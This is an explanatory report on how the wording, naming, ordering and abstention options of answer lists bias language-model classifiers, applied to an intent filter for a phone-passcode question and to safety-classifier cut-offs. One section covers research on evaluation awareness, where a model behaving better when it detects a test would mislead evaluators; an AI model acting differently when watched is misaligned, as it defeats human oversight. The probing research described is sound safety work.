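Older experiments on chat models found an effect that did not appear in Jev. In 2024, Valkanova and Yordanov had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs, each with two equally important qualifications. One candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had the reverse. The researchers then added a decoy with two years of decision-making and five of patient care, which was worse than the first candidate on both.

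Adding the decoy usually made the models more likely to choose the first candidate. GPT-3.5 showed this attraction effect for all six jobs and GPT-4 for five, but the average effect was larger in GPT-4. Rescaling cannot produce such a rise. A detailed warning about decoys, with an example, did not reliably reduce the effect. Some candidates who were better qualified but ineligible because they had no work permit also changed the models' choices, though less consistently. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

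Jev may have behaved differently because of the task rather than the type of model. Candidates had numbers or degrees that showed exactly how the decoy was worse, but labels such as "card arrival", "malicious" and "benign" have none. A developer probably has more reason to expect the similarity effect than the attraction effect.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, changed the context but kept the options the same. In 140,000 trials, they asked 12 models to choose between a standard version of a product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or as a practical matter, such as a routine replacement. On average, models chose the expensive version more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure.

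This is weaker evidence of error than the hiring study. A shopper who mentions a treat may well want something better, so a helpful assistant could reasonably change its recommendation. For the phone question, adding this context resembles adding a sentence to the user's message rather than adding an option to the list. But the context had the most effect when a model had no strong preference without it, which matters for ambiguous requests.

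### Newer and reasoning models

None of these studies shows that newer models, larger models or models that reason before answering are reliably less affected. The attraction effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. In the shopping experiment, the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to context as the smallest, but the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. The recent commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model tested. Switching on Qwen's reasoning mode increased the effect in two of the four model sizes and reduced it in none.

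Tests of option order give similar results. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had shopping agents choose among three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, 32 for o3 and 37 for DeepSeek R1, all of which reason before answering. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compared two versions of Jev on science questions with four options. When the options were reordered, Jev 1.13 missed 16.4% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Jev 1.14 missed 22.1%. When the questions were repeated without reordering, they missed 4.1% and 7.1%.

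The best current models might still do better when a developer adds an option. Only the hiring study compared generations of a model on an added option. Sun and colleagues varied context, and the last two studies varied order.

### A prediction for the phone question

The figures below are predictions, since none of these studies asked a model about malice. Suppose a model like Jev is offered the options "theft" and "own phone", and puts the odds of theft at 1 to 6. "Own phone" then corresponds to the correct label and "theft" to its rival.

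| Change to the list | Perfect reasoner | Prediction for a model like Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Add "checking the weather" | Odds of theft stay at 1 to 6 | About 1 to 5 for some messages and 1 to 7 for others |
| Add "helping a relative" | Odds of theft stay at 1 to 6 | Little change on average, but about 1 to 4.5 or 1 to 8 for individual messages |
| Add "blackmail" | Odds of theft stay at 1 to 6 | About 1 to 6.6 on average, because the new option takes more from "theft" |
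| Add "harmless" to "malicious" (10%) and "benign" (90%) | "Malicious" stays at 10% | "Malicious" falls to about 9%, rather than the 5% that Luce's rule predicts |

The last prediction is the least certain, because Rajput and colleagues paraphrased the less likely label and "benign" is the more likely one here.

Replacing an option could have a much larger effect. If the developer swaps "own phone" for "writing a story", a perfect reasoner's probability of theft rises from 14% to 67%, a change of 2.5 nats. Nobody has measured how much error Jev would add to this. If the error were 0.5 nats, about the most that one added option caused for bank messages, Jev's answer would be 55% or 77%. A filter with a 50% cut-off would block the message in either case, mainly because of the developer's choice of contrast option.

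## What the options are called

A developer who wants a filter to catch people planning harm could call that option "malicious", "harmful", "suspicious" or "policy violation". In ordinary English, "malicious" describes a purpose, "harmful" a result and "suspicious" the evidence, while a "policy violation" depends on a company's rules. The daughter who asks how to get into her father's phone means no harm, but her question could look suspicious and might fall under a rule against helping people get past locks. Unless the developer defines the options, a model should give the four names different probabilities.

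If the developer gives all four names the same definition, such as "the sender wants to use the answer against someone", they describe the same option and should get the same probability. The studies below tested names that contradict their definitions or mean nothing, and found that models often follow the name at least in part. None of them compared these four names.

### Probability that goes to synonyms

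A program that reads a chat model's answer from its next-word probabilities usually uses only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to one. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, point out that this discards the probability the model gave to synonyms of those options, which makes the answer look more certain than it is.

Suppose a model is describing a sender, and its next word is "malicious" with a probability of 2%, "harmful" with 10% and "benign" with 8%. If the answer options are "malicious" and "benign", and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the probability of "malicious" is 20%. If the options are "harmful" and "benign", the probability of "harmful" is 56%. The model's original next-word probabilities are the same in both cases.

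To fix this, Badhe and colleagues add up the scores of words close in meaning to each label, which gives 50% in this example. On collections of online comments, this method made two small models more accurate and better calibrated. A developer who used it to judge intent would have to decide whether "suspicious" is close enough to "malicious" to count.

### Swapping names and definitions

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* used 1,200 two-option questions, 300 each about invoices, security alerts, customer-service conversations and agent traces (records of what an AI agent did). The security questions are the closest to judgments of intent, because the model had to decide whether an alert reflected "genuinely malicious or unauthorised activity".

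For an agent trace, "yes" at first meant a human should inspect the run, and "no" meant nobody needed to. The researchers then swapped the two names and stated their new meanings in the input. A model that chose the same name after the swap had therefore reversed its decision.

They did the same with other pairs of names, including 0 and 1, which have no obvious positive or negative meaning here. The table shows how many decisions flipped in Laya, a small open decision model, and in Jev.

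| Names | Laya | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| no / yes | 76.9% | 32.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 31.9% |
| absent / present | 47.8% | 15.2% |
| negative / positive | 48.3% | 4.2% |
| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 1.7% |

At most 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed when the researchers repeated a question exactly, so random variation explains little of the effect of changing the option names. Random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce" did about as well as 0 and 1 as option names. Laya had 93% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and harmless alerts) on the security questions with the original pairing, but swapping "yes" and "no" flipped 75% of its decisions.

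A third model, Open-Jev, flipped 19.5% of its decisions when the options were called "yes" and "no" but 26% when they were called A and B, so letters are not always neutral. Open-Jev was only slightly better than chance before the swap, and may have favoured one definition regardless of the text.

These flip rates probably exaggerate the effect of changing "malicious" to "harmful", because developers wouldn't sensibly define "yes" as "no". The original pairings are a better guide because every name matched its definition. Laya's balanced accuracy was 90% with "false" and "true", 87% with "no" and "yes", and 75% with "negative" and "positive". Switching between reasonable names could therefore lower balanced accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, even with the same definitions.

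### Why a new cut-off cannot repair a reversed ranking

A developer whose filter makes too many mistakes can often improve it by moving the cut-off, for example by blocking messages that score above 70% instead of 50%. This works only if the model tends to give malicious cases higher scores than harmless ones.

The usual measure of how well scores rank cases is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and random scores give 50%. Across the four tasks, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered Laya's AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%, so it usually ranked the harmless case higher.

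If two malicious alerts score 0.2 and 0.3 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.8, a cut-off of 0.5 blocks both harmless alerts and lets both malicious ones through. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 catches one malicious alert but still blocks both harmless ones, and raising it to 0.9 blocks nothing. Moving the cut-off changes how far down the ranking to block, but it cannot change the order of the alerts. Reversing Laya's ranking would raise its AUC to 76.8%, but the developer would first need correctly labelled cases to discover that the ranking was backwards.

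Other names harmed the ranking less. Swapping "negative" and "positive" flipped 48% of Laya's decisions but lowered its AUC only from 82.6% to 75.8%, so a new cut-off might recover many of them. With "yes" and "no", Jev's AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, which is only a little better than chance, so neither a new cut-off nor reversing the ranking would help much.

### Neutral names on longer lists

These results suggest calling the options 0 and 1 and putting all the meaning in the definitions. With two options, this lowered Laya's balanced accuracy only slightly, from 87% with "no" and "yes" to 84%. But on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, its accuracy fell by half.

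| Names on the longer lists | Laya's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original names | 56.4% |
| Letters (A, B, C) | 27.8% |
| Numbers (option 1, option 2) | 25.9% |
| Original names, each moved to the next definition | 15.5% |

One reason may be that the original names contained much of the answer. In one question, Laya had to work out which number a short program would store. The correct option was named "0" and defined as "The exact integer result is 0", and Laya gave it 50%. When the researchers moved the name "0" to the definition for −17, Laya chose that option instead, with 41%. Replacing "0" with a letter removes this clue, and a longer list gives the model more letters to match with definitions. The researchers did not test this explanation. The longer questions also came from a different dataset, on which Laya was already weak, so the researchers treat the result as only a rough indication.

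Neutral names can also hurt performance when there are only two options. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model given labelled examples in the prompt detected illicit promotion better with meaningful labels than with abstract ones, whether there were two categories or more. A developer with a list of four intentions should therefore test both neutral and meaningful names on real messages.

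That trial should compare individual answers as well as total accuracy. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then asked them again with only the option labels changed. It got 39 right both times, but 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original questions exactly changed only four answers.

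Models can favor one label over others even when the labels are meaningless. When Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick freely among four arbitrary codes, one version of Cohere's Command chose "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of where that code appeared on the list.

### Training on labelled examples

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, rearranged the definitions attached to category names in three political datasets. For each text, they checked whether a model followed the new definition or gave the originally correct name. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small chat model, averaged over ten rearrangements.

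| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition | Gave the original name | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

They then trained Mistral-7B and a Llama model on texts that people had labelled under the original definitions. Training made the models better at the ordinary task, but after a rearrangement they gave the original name 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before training. The share of answers that followed the new definition rose reliably in only one of six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points.

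A filter trained on thousands of messages labelled "malicious" could have the same problem. If the company later narrows its definition, the filter may keep applying the old one. Mishra and colleagues did not test this case, because they moved whole definitions rather than narrowing them. In the case they did test, adding examples to the prompt with labels that match the new definitions partly fixed the problem.

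Training can also make misleading names much less harmful. *SALSA* (2025) tested whether one sentence follows from another, with "Y" and "N" as the answers. Reversing the letters gave the worst results in an untrained model, but training removed most of the difference. This is compatible with the finding by Mishra and colleagues if the *SALSA* model learned the reversed letters during training, because Mishra and colleagues changed the definitions only after training.

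Definitions do have some influence. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27, which suggests that it used both the names and the definitions. In a logic task with plainly wrong definitions, GPT-4 identified the contradiction and declined to answer. Declining may be the best response to a list that looks like a mistake, but a model cannot do so if it must return one of the options.

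### The word "no", its position and the verdict

A model could answer "no" because of its judgment, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for whichever answer comes last. Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials across ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Huang asked models "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. Let d be the probability that the model's answer supports the action when the question is "Do you approve?", minus the same probability when the question is "Do you oppose?" Then d is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for a model that always answers "no", and +1 for one that always answers "yes".

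Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂), and calculated:

pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was about −0.49. The pull of the word was therefore −0.70, towards "no", and the pull of the position was −0.21, towards the answer printed last. (Fewer than half of this model's planned sets of matched questions had complete answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

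In these questions, "yes" still always stands for the affirmative verdict, so Huang also had models answer with A or B and varied which letter meant "yes". Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its problem was mainly the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its d₁ was only −0.08, so a simple check with opposite questions would have found almost nothing wrong, but with the letters it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever one meant "yes". In ordinary yes-or-no questions, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out.

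Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict was 0.42 when Huang reversed the question by changing "approve" to "oppose". When Huang asked about the opposite action instead, the pull fell to 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero, and a pull of 0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. A developer who checks "Is this message malicious?" against "Is this message harmless?" might get a different result from checking it against "Is this message not malicious?"

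Wording, like an added option, matters most when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where p is the probability of siding with the action. The model's own view of the action is θ, which runs from −1 to 1 and which Huang measured with numerical ratings. The push from the wording is m, and a smaller s means a sharper switch between the two answers. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

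Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. The two wordings give 99.8% and 97.1% if the model strongly favours the action (θ = 1), but 82% and 18% if it is undecided (θ = 0).

Reasoning before answering reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's d₁ closer to zero by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, the most reasoning almost eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.22 with high reasoning effort.

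Huang also avoided answer options by asking models to state a decision in their own words and having another model record it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of responses, and the recorded decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings. A yes-or-no question can therefore fail to measure a model's fairly stable judgment. However, the dilemmas gave models two clear courses of action, while the sender of an ambiguous message may have many possible purposes.

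### Asking the question both ways

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested opposite questions on tasks closer to safety filtering. They asked 14 models "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?" about the same text, and counted a contradiction when a model gave the same answer to both. They did the same for a chatbot's replies to prohibited requests, with one question asking whether the reply gave usable guidance and the other asking whether it avoided doing so. The other two tasks were about truthfulness and grammar. The table shows how often some of the models gave contradictory answers.

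| Model | Toxicity | Prohibited guidance | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.9% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.2% | 80.1% | 66.3% |

A model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time. The rates may include some ordinary variation between runs, but that could hardly explain Qwen's 70.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B did reasonably well on prohibited guidance, so a model can pass this check on one task and fail it badly on another. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and some used it to justify contradictory answers.

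Huang and Hwang and colleagues both take such a contradiction to show that the answer reflects the form of the question as well as the text or action being judged, so a single yes-or-no answer is not a reliable record of the model's view. Both also find that some models tend to say "yes" and others "no", so no single correction would suit them all. Lowering every "malicious" score to allow for a tendency to say "yes" would make the scores less accurate for a model that tends to say "no".

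Hwang and colleagues found that the Llama models leaned slightly towards "yes" and OpenAI's models slightly towards "no", and they attribute this difference to the model family. Huang, however, found different kinds of bias within the same family, and neither a model's age nor its size explained the differences. Huang's design is better for finding causes, because Hwang and colleagues did not separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict.

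### Is the user testing the model?

Whether a user is testing a model is also a question about the user's purpose. Researchers want to know whether models can tell when they are being tested, because a model that behaves better during tests would make the results misleading. The next two studies probed models' internal states, as Wu and Shi did with Gemma, instead of giving the models a list of answers. They do not show how answer options affect a verdict, but they raise a similar problem, because a researcher has to build a probe for "test" by contrasting tests with something else.

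*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a common way researchers try to measure a model's awareness of being tested. They take the model's average internal state on prompts that announce a test and subtract its average state on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score how well this difference separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls as models get larger.

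Noël wrote six introductions that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, and put them around identical tasks. Noël tried the 36 resulting contrasts on four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The score rose with size in 21 contrasts and fell in 15. With one test introduction fixed, changing only the ordinary-use introduction moved the correlation between score and size from 0.94 to −0.82. A researcher could have reached either published conclusion by choosing different prompts.

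Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both directions again in two other model families. The results do not refute every claim about size, since Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after the one correction Noël could apply. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs of introductions, and possibly many more, but researchers usually use one.

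Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect a test or only its layout, since standard tests are often multiple-choice and ordinary users write more freely. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with standard test questions and ordinary chat messages, then rewrote chat messages in the format of a test. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Giving chat messages a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

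Devbunova then trained another probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. It labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages as tests and correctly labelled all the conversational test prompts. This remedy may be weaker than it appears, because the conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues and the probe may have learned to detect that collection. Devbunova also used only one model.

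Anyone building a probe for malicious intent would also have to choose which benign examples to contrast with the malicious ones. If the malicious examples were blunt requests from a safety test and the benign ones were long, friendly chats, the probe could learn to detect bluntness instead of malice. The researcher would need both blunt and friendly examples in each group, and several different sets of benign messages.

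## Offering "unclear" or "none of these"

However carefully a developer names the options, the correct answer may not be among them. The usual remedy is to add an abstention option, such as "unclear", "cannot tell" or "none of these". These phrases sound interchangeable, but a list can fail in different ways, and each calls for a different option. Suppose a developer offers only "theft" and "writing a story":

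| Message | Problem | Option needed |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I get into a phone when I don't know the passcode?" | The message does not show why the sender is asking | "Unclear" |
| The same question, plus "I changed my code last night and forgot it" | The purpose is clear but is not on the list | "None of these" |
| The same question, plus "I'm taking my neighbour's phone tonight, and I'll put it in my novel" | Both purposes on the list are right | "Both", or permission to pick several |

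If "unclear" is the only extra option, a model may choose it for all three messages. The developer then can't tell whether to ask the sender a question, add "own phone" to the list or let the model pick more than one answer. The label "unclear" also wouldn't record that the third message reports a theft.

The developer also has to decide how much doubt justifies "unclear". Suppose a model loses 1 point for a wrong answer and c points for "unclear". Choosing an option that has probability p of being right loses 1 − p points on average, so a perfect reasoner should answer "unclear" whenever its most likely option has a probability below 1 − c. If c is 0.3, that option needs a probability of at least 70%.

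In the earlier invented example, the most likely of the four explanations, "own phone", had a probability of only 60%. When all four are on the list, the reasoner answers "unclear". When the list is "malicious" and "benign", the reasoner answers "benign", which has a probability of 90%. If the penalty for calling a thief benign is 5 points instead of 1, answering "benign" loses 0.5 points on average, and "unclear" is again the best answer. Whether "unclear" is the best answer therefore depends on the list and the penalties for mistakes, as well as on the message.

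The argument for adding "unclear" is that a model no longer has to guess, so its remaining verdicts should be more reliable. This works only if the model chooses "unclear" for doubtful messages and not for clear ones. No published experiment seems to have tested this for judgments of intent in ambiguous requests, but several have tested it on other questions.

### When every option is wrong

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they have no option to abstain. They gave models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum anyway.

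The researchers compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and be helpful.

| Model | Base version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction training, 100% after reinforcement learning |

All these versions got at least 86% of the sums right when one of the two options was correct, so poor arithmetic explains little of the difference. Further training usually made models more likely to pick a wrong answer, but DeepSeekMath was an exception.

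The prompt instructed the models to pick A or B, so some of these failures come from following instructions. When the prompt warned that the right answer might be missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 0.1% to 99%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 0% to 0.9%. Llama 3.1-405B passed 43% of the time with the original prompt and 80% on average across six wordings. These are older models, and newer ones may fail more or less often.

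People also sometimes fail to notice that a question has no right answer. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right answer. Fourteen people noticed none of the three. The average across all 50 was 2.02, so the other 36 must have averaged about 2.8.

A typed decision model can't reject the options it is given. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models given only wrong answers pick the one that seems least wrong.

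### What "insufficient information" takes away

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a character in a story has good reason to change a belief. In one story, Noor, a barista, believes a pitcher contains oat milk, but a colleague has secretly swapped it for almond milk. Tasting almond in the foam would give her good reason to change her mind. Just noticing a carton of almond milk nearby would not, because nothing connects the carton to the pitcher, and a clatter elsewhere in the coffee shop is irrelevant.

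In a small additional experiment, the researchers gave four models 90 such questions, 30 for each kind of evidence. The models first chose between saying that the belief had changed and saying that it had not. They then answered again with a third option, that there was too little information to tell. The researchers also worded the question in two ways. In the original wording, they asked whether the event had caused the character to change their belief. In the neutral wording, they asked which option best described whether the belief had changed, based only on what the character knew. The table shows how often the models said that the belief had changed.

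| Evidence | Original wording, two answers | Original wording, three answers | Neutral wording, two answers | Neutral wording, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason to change | 76.7% | 59.2% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Suggestive but too weak | 41.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| Irrelevant | 17.5% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 8.3% |

With the original wording, the third option removed 16% of the wrong claims about weak evidence but 23% of the correct claims. It helped more with irrelevant evidence, where it removed about half of the wrong claims. With the neutral wording, it removed 18% of the wrong claims about weak evidence and only 6% of the correct ones, a much better tradeoff. However, each percentage in the table is based on 120 answers, and the 6% reduction is a difference of five answers.

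If the same thing happened with intent judgments, adding an "unclear" option would make a filter let through some malicious messages it had previously caught. Out of 100 plainly malicious messages, the filter would catch 59 instead of 77 with one wording of the question, and 67 instead of 71 with the other. A developer who checked only whether false accusations had fallen would see an improvement with both wordings.

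Most of the answers that went to the third option came from "did not change". For weak evidence under the original wording, models chose "insufficient information" 38% of the time. Answers that the belief had changed fell by 7 percentage points, while answers that it had not fell by 32 points, from 58% to 27%. Among the answers that still took a side, the share saying "changed" rose from 42% to 57%. This is a shift of 0.61 nats in the log-odds of the answers chosen, though not necessarily in any model's probabilities. In surveys, offering "don't know" usually leaves the balance between the other answers about the same.

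Choosing "insufficient information" was not clearly a mistake here. The benchmark's correct answer is "did not change" when the evidence is too weak, but a reader could reasonably argue that nobody can tell what Noor concluded from the carton.

"Benign", like "did not change", is a natural answer for a model that has found nothing definite. If "unclear" mainly replaced "benign", malicious messages would make up a larger share of the remaining verdicts even though the filter had caught no more of them. A company that reported only that share might conclude that its users had become more dangerous.

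### Texts that support no label

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used texts that named a person but gave no evidence of their occupation, age or country. One text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The researchers told models to label only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot_determine".

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "cannot_determine" for all three facts every time. When the name was famous, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation in 17% of texts, their age group in 15% and their country in 7%. It never did this for invented names. Of the labels it supplied for famous names, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a developer who checked them against the facts would have found hardly any errors.

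All three models used "cannot_determine" less reliably for gender, which they often guessed from the person's name. Luna chose it for gender in only 68% of texts, although the same rule applied. So a model can abstain perfectly on one question and guess on another in the same prompt.

Adding one sentence to the instructions changed how often Luna guessed. When the prompt promised a bonus for specific labels, the share of famous people whom Luna labeled with their remembered occupation rose from 17% to 29%. The cost rule predicts this, because abstaining would forfeit the bonus. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised the share to 26%. If Luna had counted unsupported labels as errors, the warning should have made it guess less. Wang and Song suggest that Luna took accuracy to mean agreement with the facts, which would make a remembered occupation seem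 like a safe answer.

The equivalent for the phone question would be to answer "own phone" because most people who ask have locked themselves out. That kind of answer is wrong by definition in the annotation task, where the label has to come from the text. But a safety filter may have good reason to use what is known about typical senders. The developer should therefore say whether "unclear" means that the message does not reveal the purpose, or that the purpose remains doubtful even after considering who usually asks.

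### Ignored in one task, overused in another

In *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the same models overused one abstention option and neglected another. Some questions asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown, and "unknown" was correct for half of them. Others were multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed. The table shows results with full instructions.

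| Model | True or false conclusions judged correctly | Unknown conclusions judged correctly | Questions with no right option recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21% | 76% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 52% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 27% | 29% |

Llama got 86% of the unknown conclusions right but only 18% of the true or false ones, which is worse than guessing among three answers. It seems to have answered "unknown" whether or not the evidence settled the question, so the 86% is weak evidence of caution. On the multiple-choice task, it hardly ever identified questions that had no right answer. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency on the first task and missed most of the unknown conclusions. A test with only unknown conclusions would have ranked Llama first and GPT-4o last.

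When the researchers listed the options without explaining them, every model recognised 5% or fewer of the questions with no right option. But accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions rose, from 13% to 89% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The full instructions had apparently confused that model, so its other multiple-choice scores may also reflect the prompt more than its judgment.

Models did worst when several options were right. With full instructions, no model identified more than 4% of these questions, and two identified none. This may partly reflect how the researchers asked or scored the questions, but it still suggests that a developer should not expect a model to report that a sender is both curious and malicious unless the answer options make that easy.

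Trying to make a model more careful can also lead it to abstain too often. Wang and Song stopped Luna's guesses about occupation, age and country by adding a sentence warning that the person might merely share a name with a public figure. But the warning also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 86% to 78% in texts whose pronouns gave the answer, partly because unjustified abstentions rose from 8% to 11%. Replacing the misleading name with a placeholder worked better, since it also stopped the guesses but raised accuracy on gender to 100%.

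### Compromise options

Some developers might prefer a middle option such as "possibly malicious". This option makes a claim about the sender, so choosing it is not abstaining. A model might also choose it because it sounds reasonable.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured how often people and 15 models choose such options. They took 307 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and added two more actions to each, so that participants and models chose among four. One added action was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone left out of the original choices.

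The prompt asked models to consider whether each action was ethical, practical and likely to resolve the conflict. With this prompt, the two new options received an average of 58% of choices across the 12 models tested with several prompts. With a neutral prompt, their share fell in every model, to an average of 49%. With a prompt that stressed resolving the conflict, the average was 60%. For GPT-4o, the share ranged from 41% with a prompt about ethics alone to 59% with the one about conflict.

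A model choosing at random would pick one of the new options half the time, so the 49% rate isn't evidence that models generally prefer compromise. The wording of the options may have mattered more. The 15 models chose the new options 41% of the time on average when people had written them, and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. People chose them 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the gap in the models' choices.

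These dilemmas were about what to do, and a compromise can be the best action even when all the facts are known. But whether someone plans to steal a phone is a question of fact, and an answer is not more accurate just because it lies between two others. Models also chose the compromises much less often in dilemmas about safety and security, the category closest to misuse. The study therefore gives little reason to predict that models would strongly favor "possibly malicious", and more reason to expect their use of it to vary with the prompt and with how well the option is worded.

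### An "unclear" option for the phone question

The evidence supports offering "unclear", but it doesn't show that doing so makes the remaining verdicts reliable. In the most encouraging result, two recent models always abstained on occupation, age and country when the text contained nothing relevant and the instructions said exactly when to abstain. Ambiguous requests are harder because they do contain something relevant. A question about getting past a passcode, like Noor's carton of almond milk, suggests an answer without settling it. With that kind of evidence, the extra option left most of the wrong claims in place and removed some correct ones.

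A developer could avoid part of this problem by asking the model both whether the message shows why the sender is asking and how likely "malicious" is compared with "benign". The model would have to answer the second question even after saying no to the first, so the developer would still have a probability of malice, which an "unclear" answer alone could hide. Nobody appears to have tested this on intent. Some models' answers to one question change when another is in the same prompt, so it would be safer to ask the two in separate prompts.

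Any test of an "unclear" option needs plainly malicious and plainly harmless messages as well as ambiguous ones. With only ambiguous messages, a model that answered "unclear" to everything would get a perfect score. The test should also include messages whose purpose is obvious but missing from the answer options, such as the one from the person who changed their code last night. If the model calls those "unclear" too, the developer needs to add "none of these" or, better, "own phone".

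## Safety classifiers and refusals

A verdict such as "malicious" or "unclear" affects users only when a system acts on it. Many safety classifiers give each message a probability of being harmful, and the company chooses cut-offs above which the chatbot gives a restricted answer or none at all. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when Anthropic's filters flag a message to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, an older and less capable model answers instead.

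### Choosing the cut-off

A filter can make two mistakes. It can block a harmless sender (a false alarm) or let a malicious one through (a miss). If a message has a probability p of being malicious, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and answering it costs p × C(miss). Blocking is cheaper when p is above

t = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The cut-off is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad. Lundberg's juror should be 90% sure before convicting, which follows from the same rule if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

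The derivation assumes that everyone who isn't malicious falls under 1 − p, so p has to be a probability over all explanations. In the invented phone example, 10 of 100 senders are thieves, and the cut-off is 20%. A filter that uses the correct 10% answers all 100, and the penalty for missing the thieves is 10 × 4 = 40 points. A filter whose only options are "theft" and "writing a story" estimates a 67% probability of theft and blocks all 100, and the penalty for false alarms is 90 points.

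To get from the 67% back to 10%, a developer would need to know how likely it is that one of the two listed explanations is right. The options "malicious" and "benign" avoid this problem because together they cover every user.

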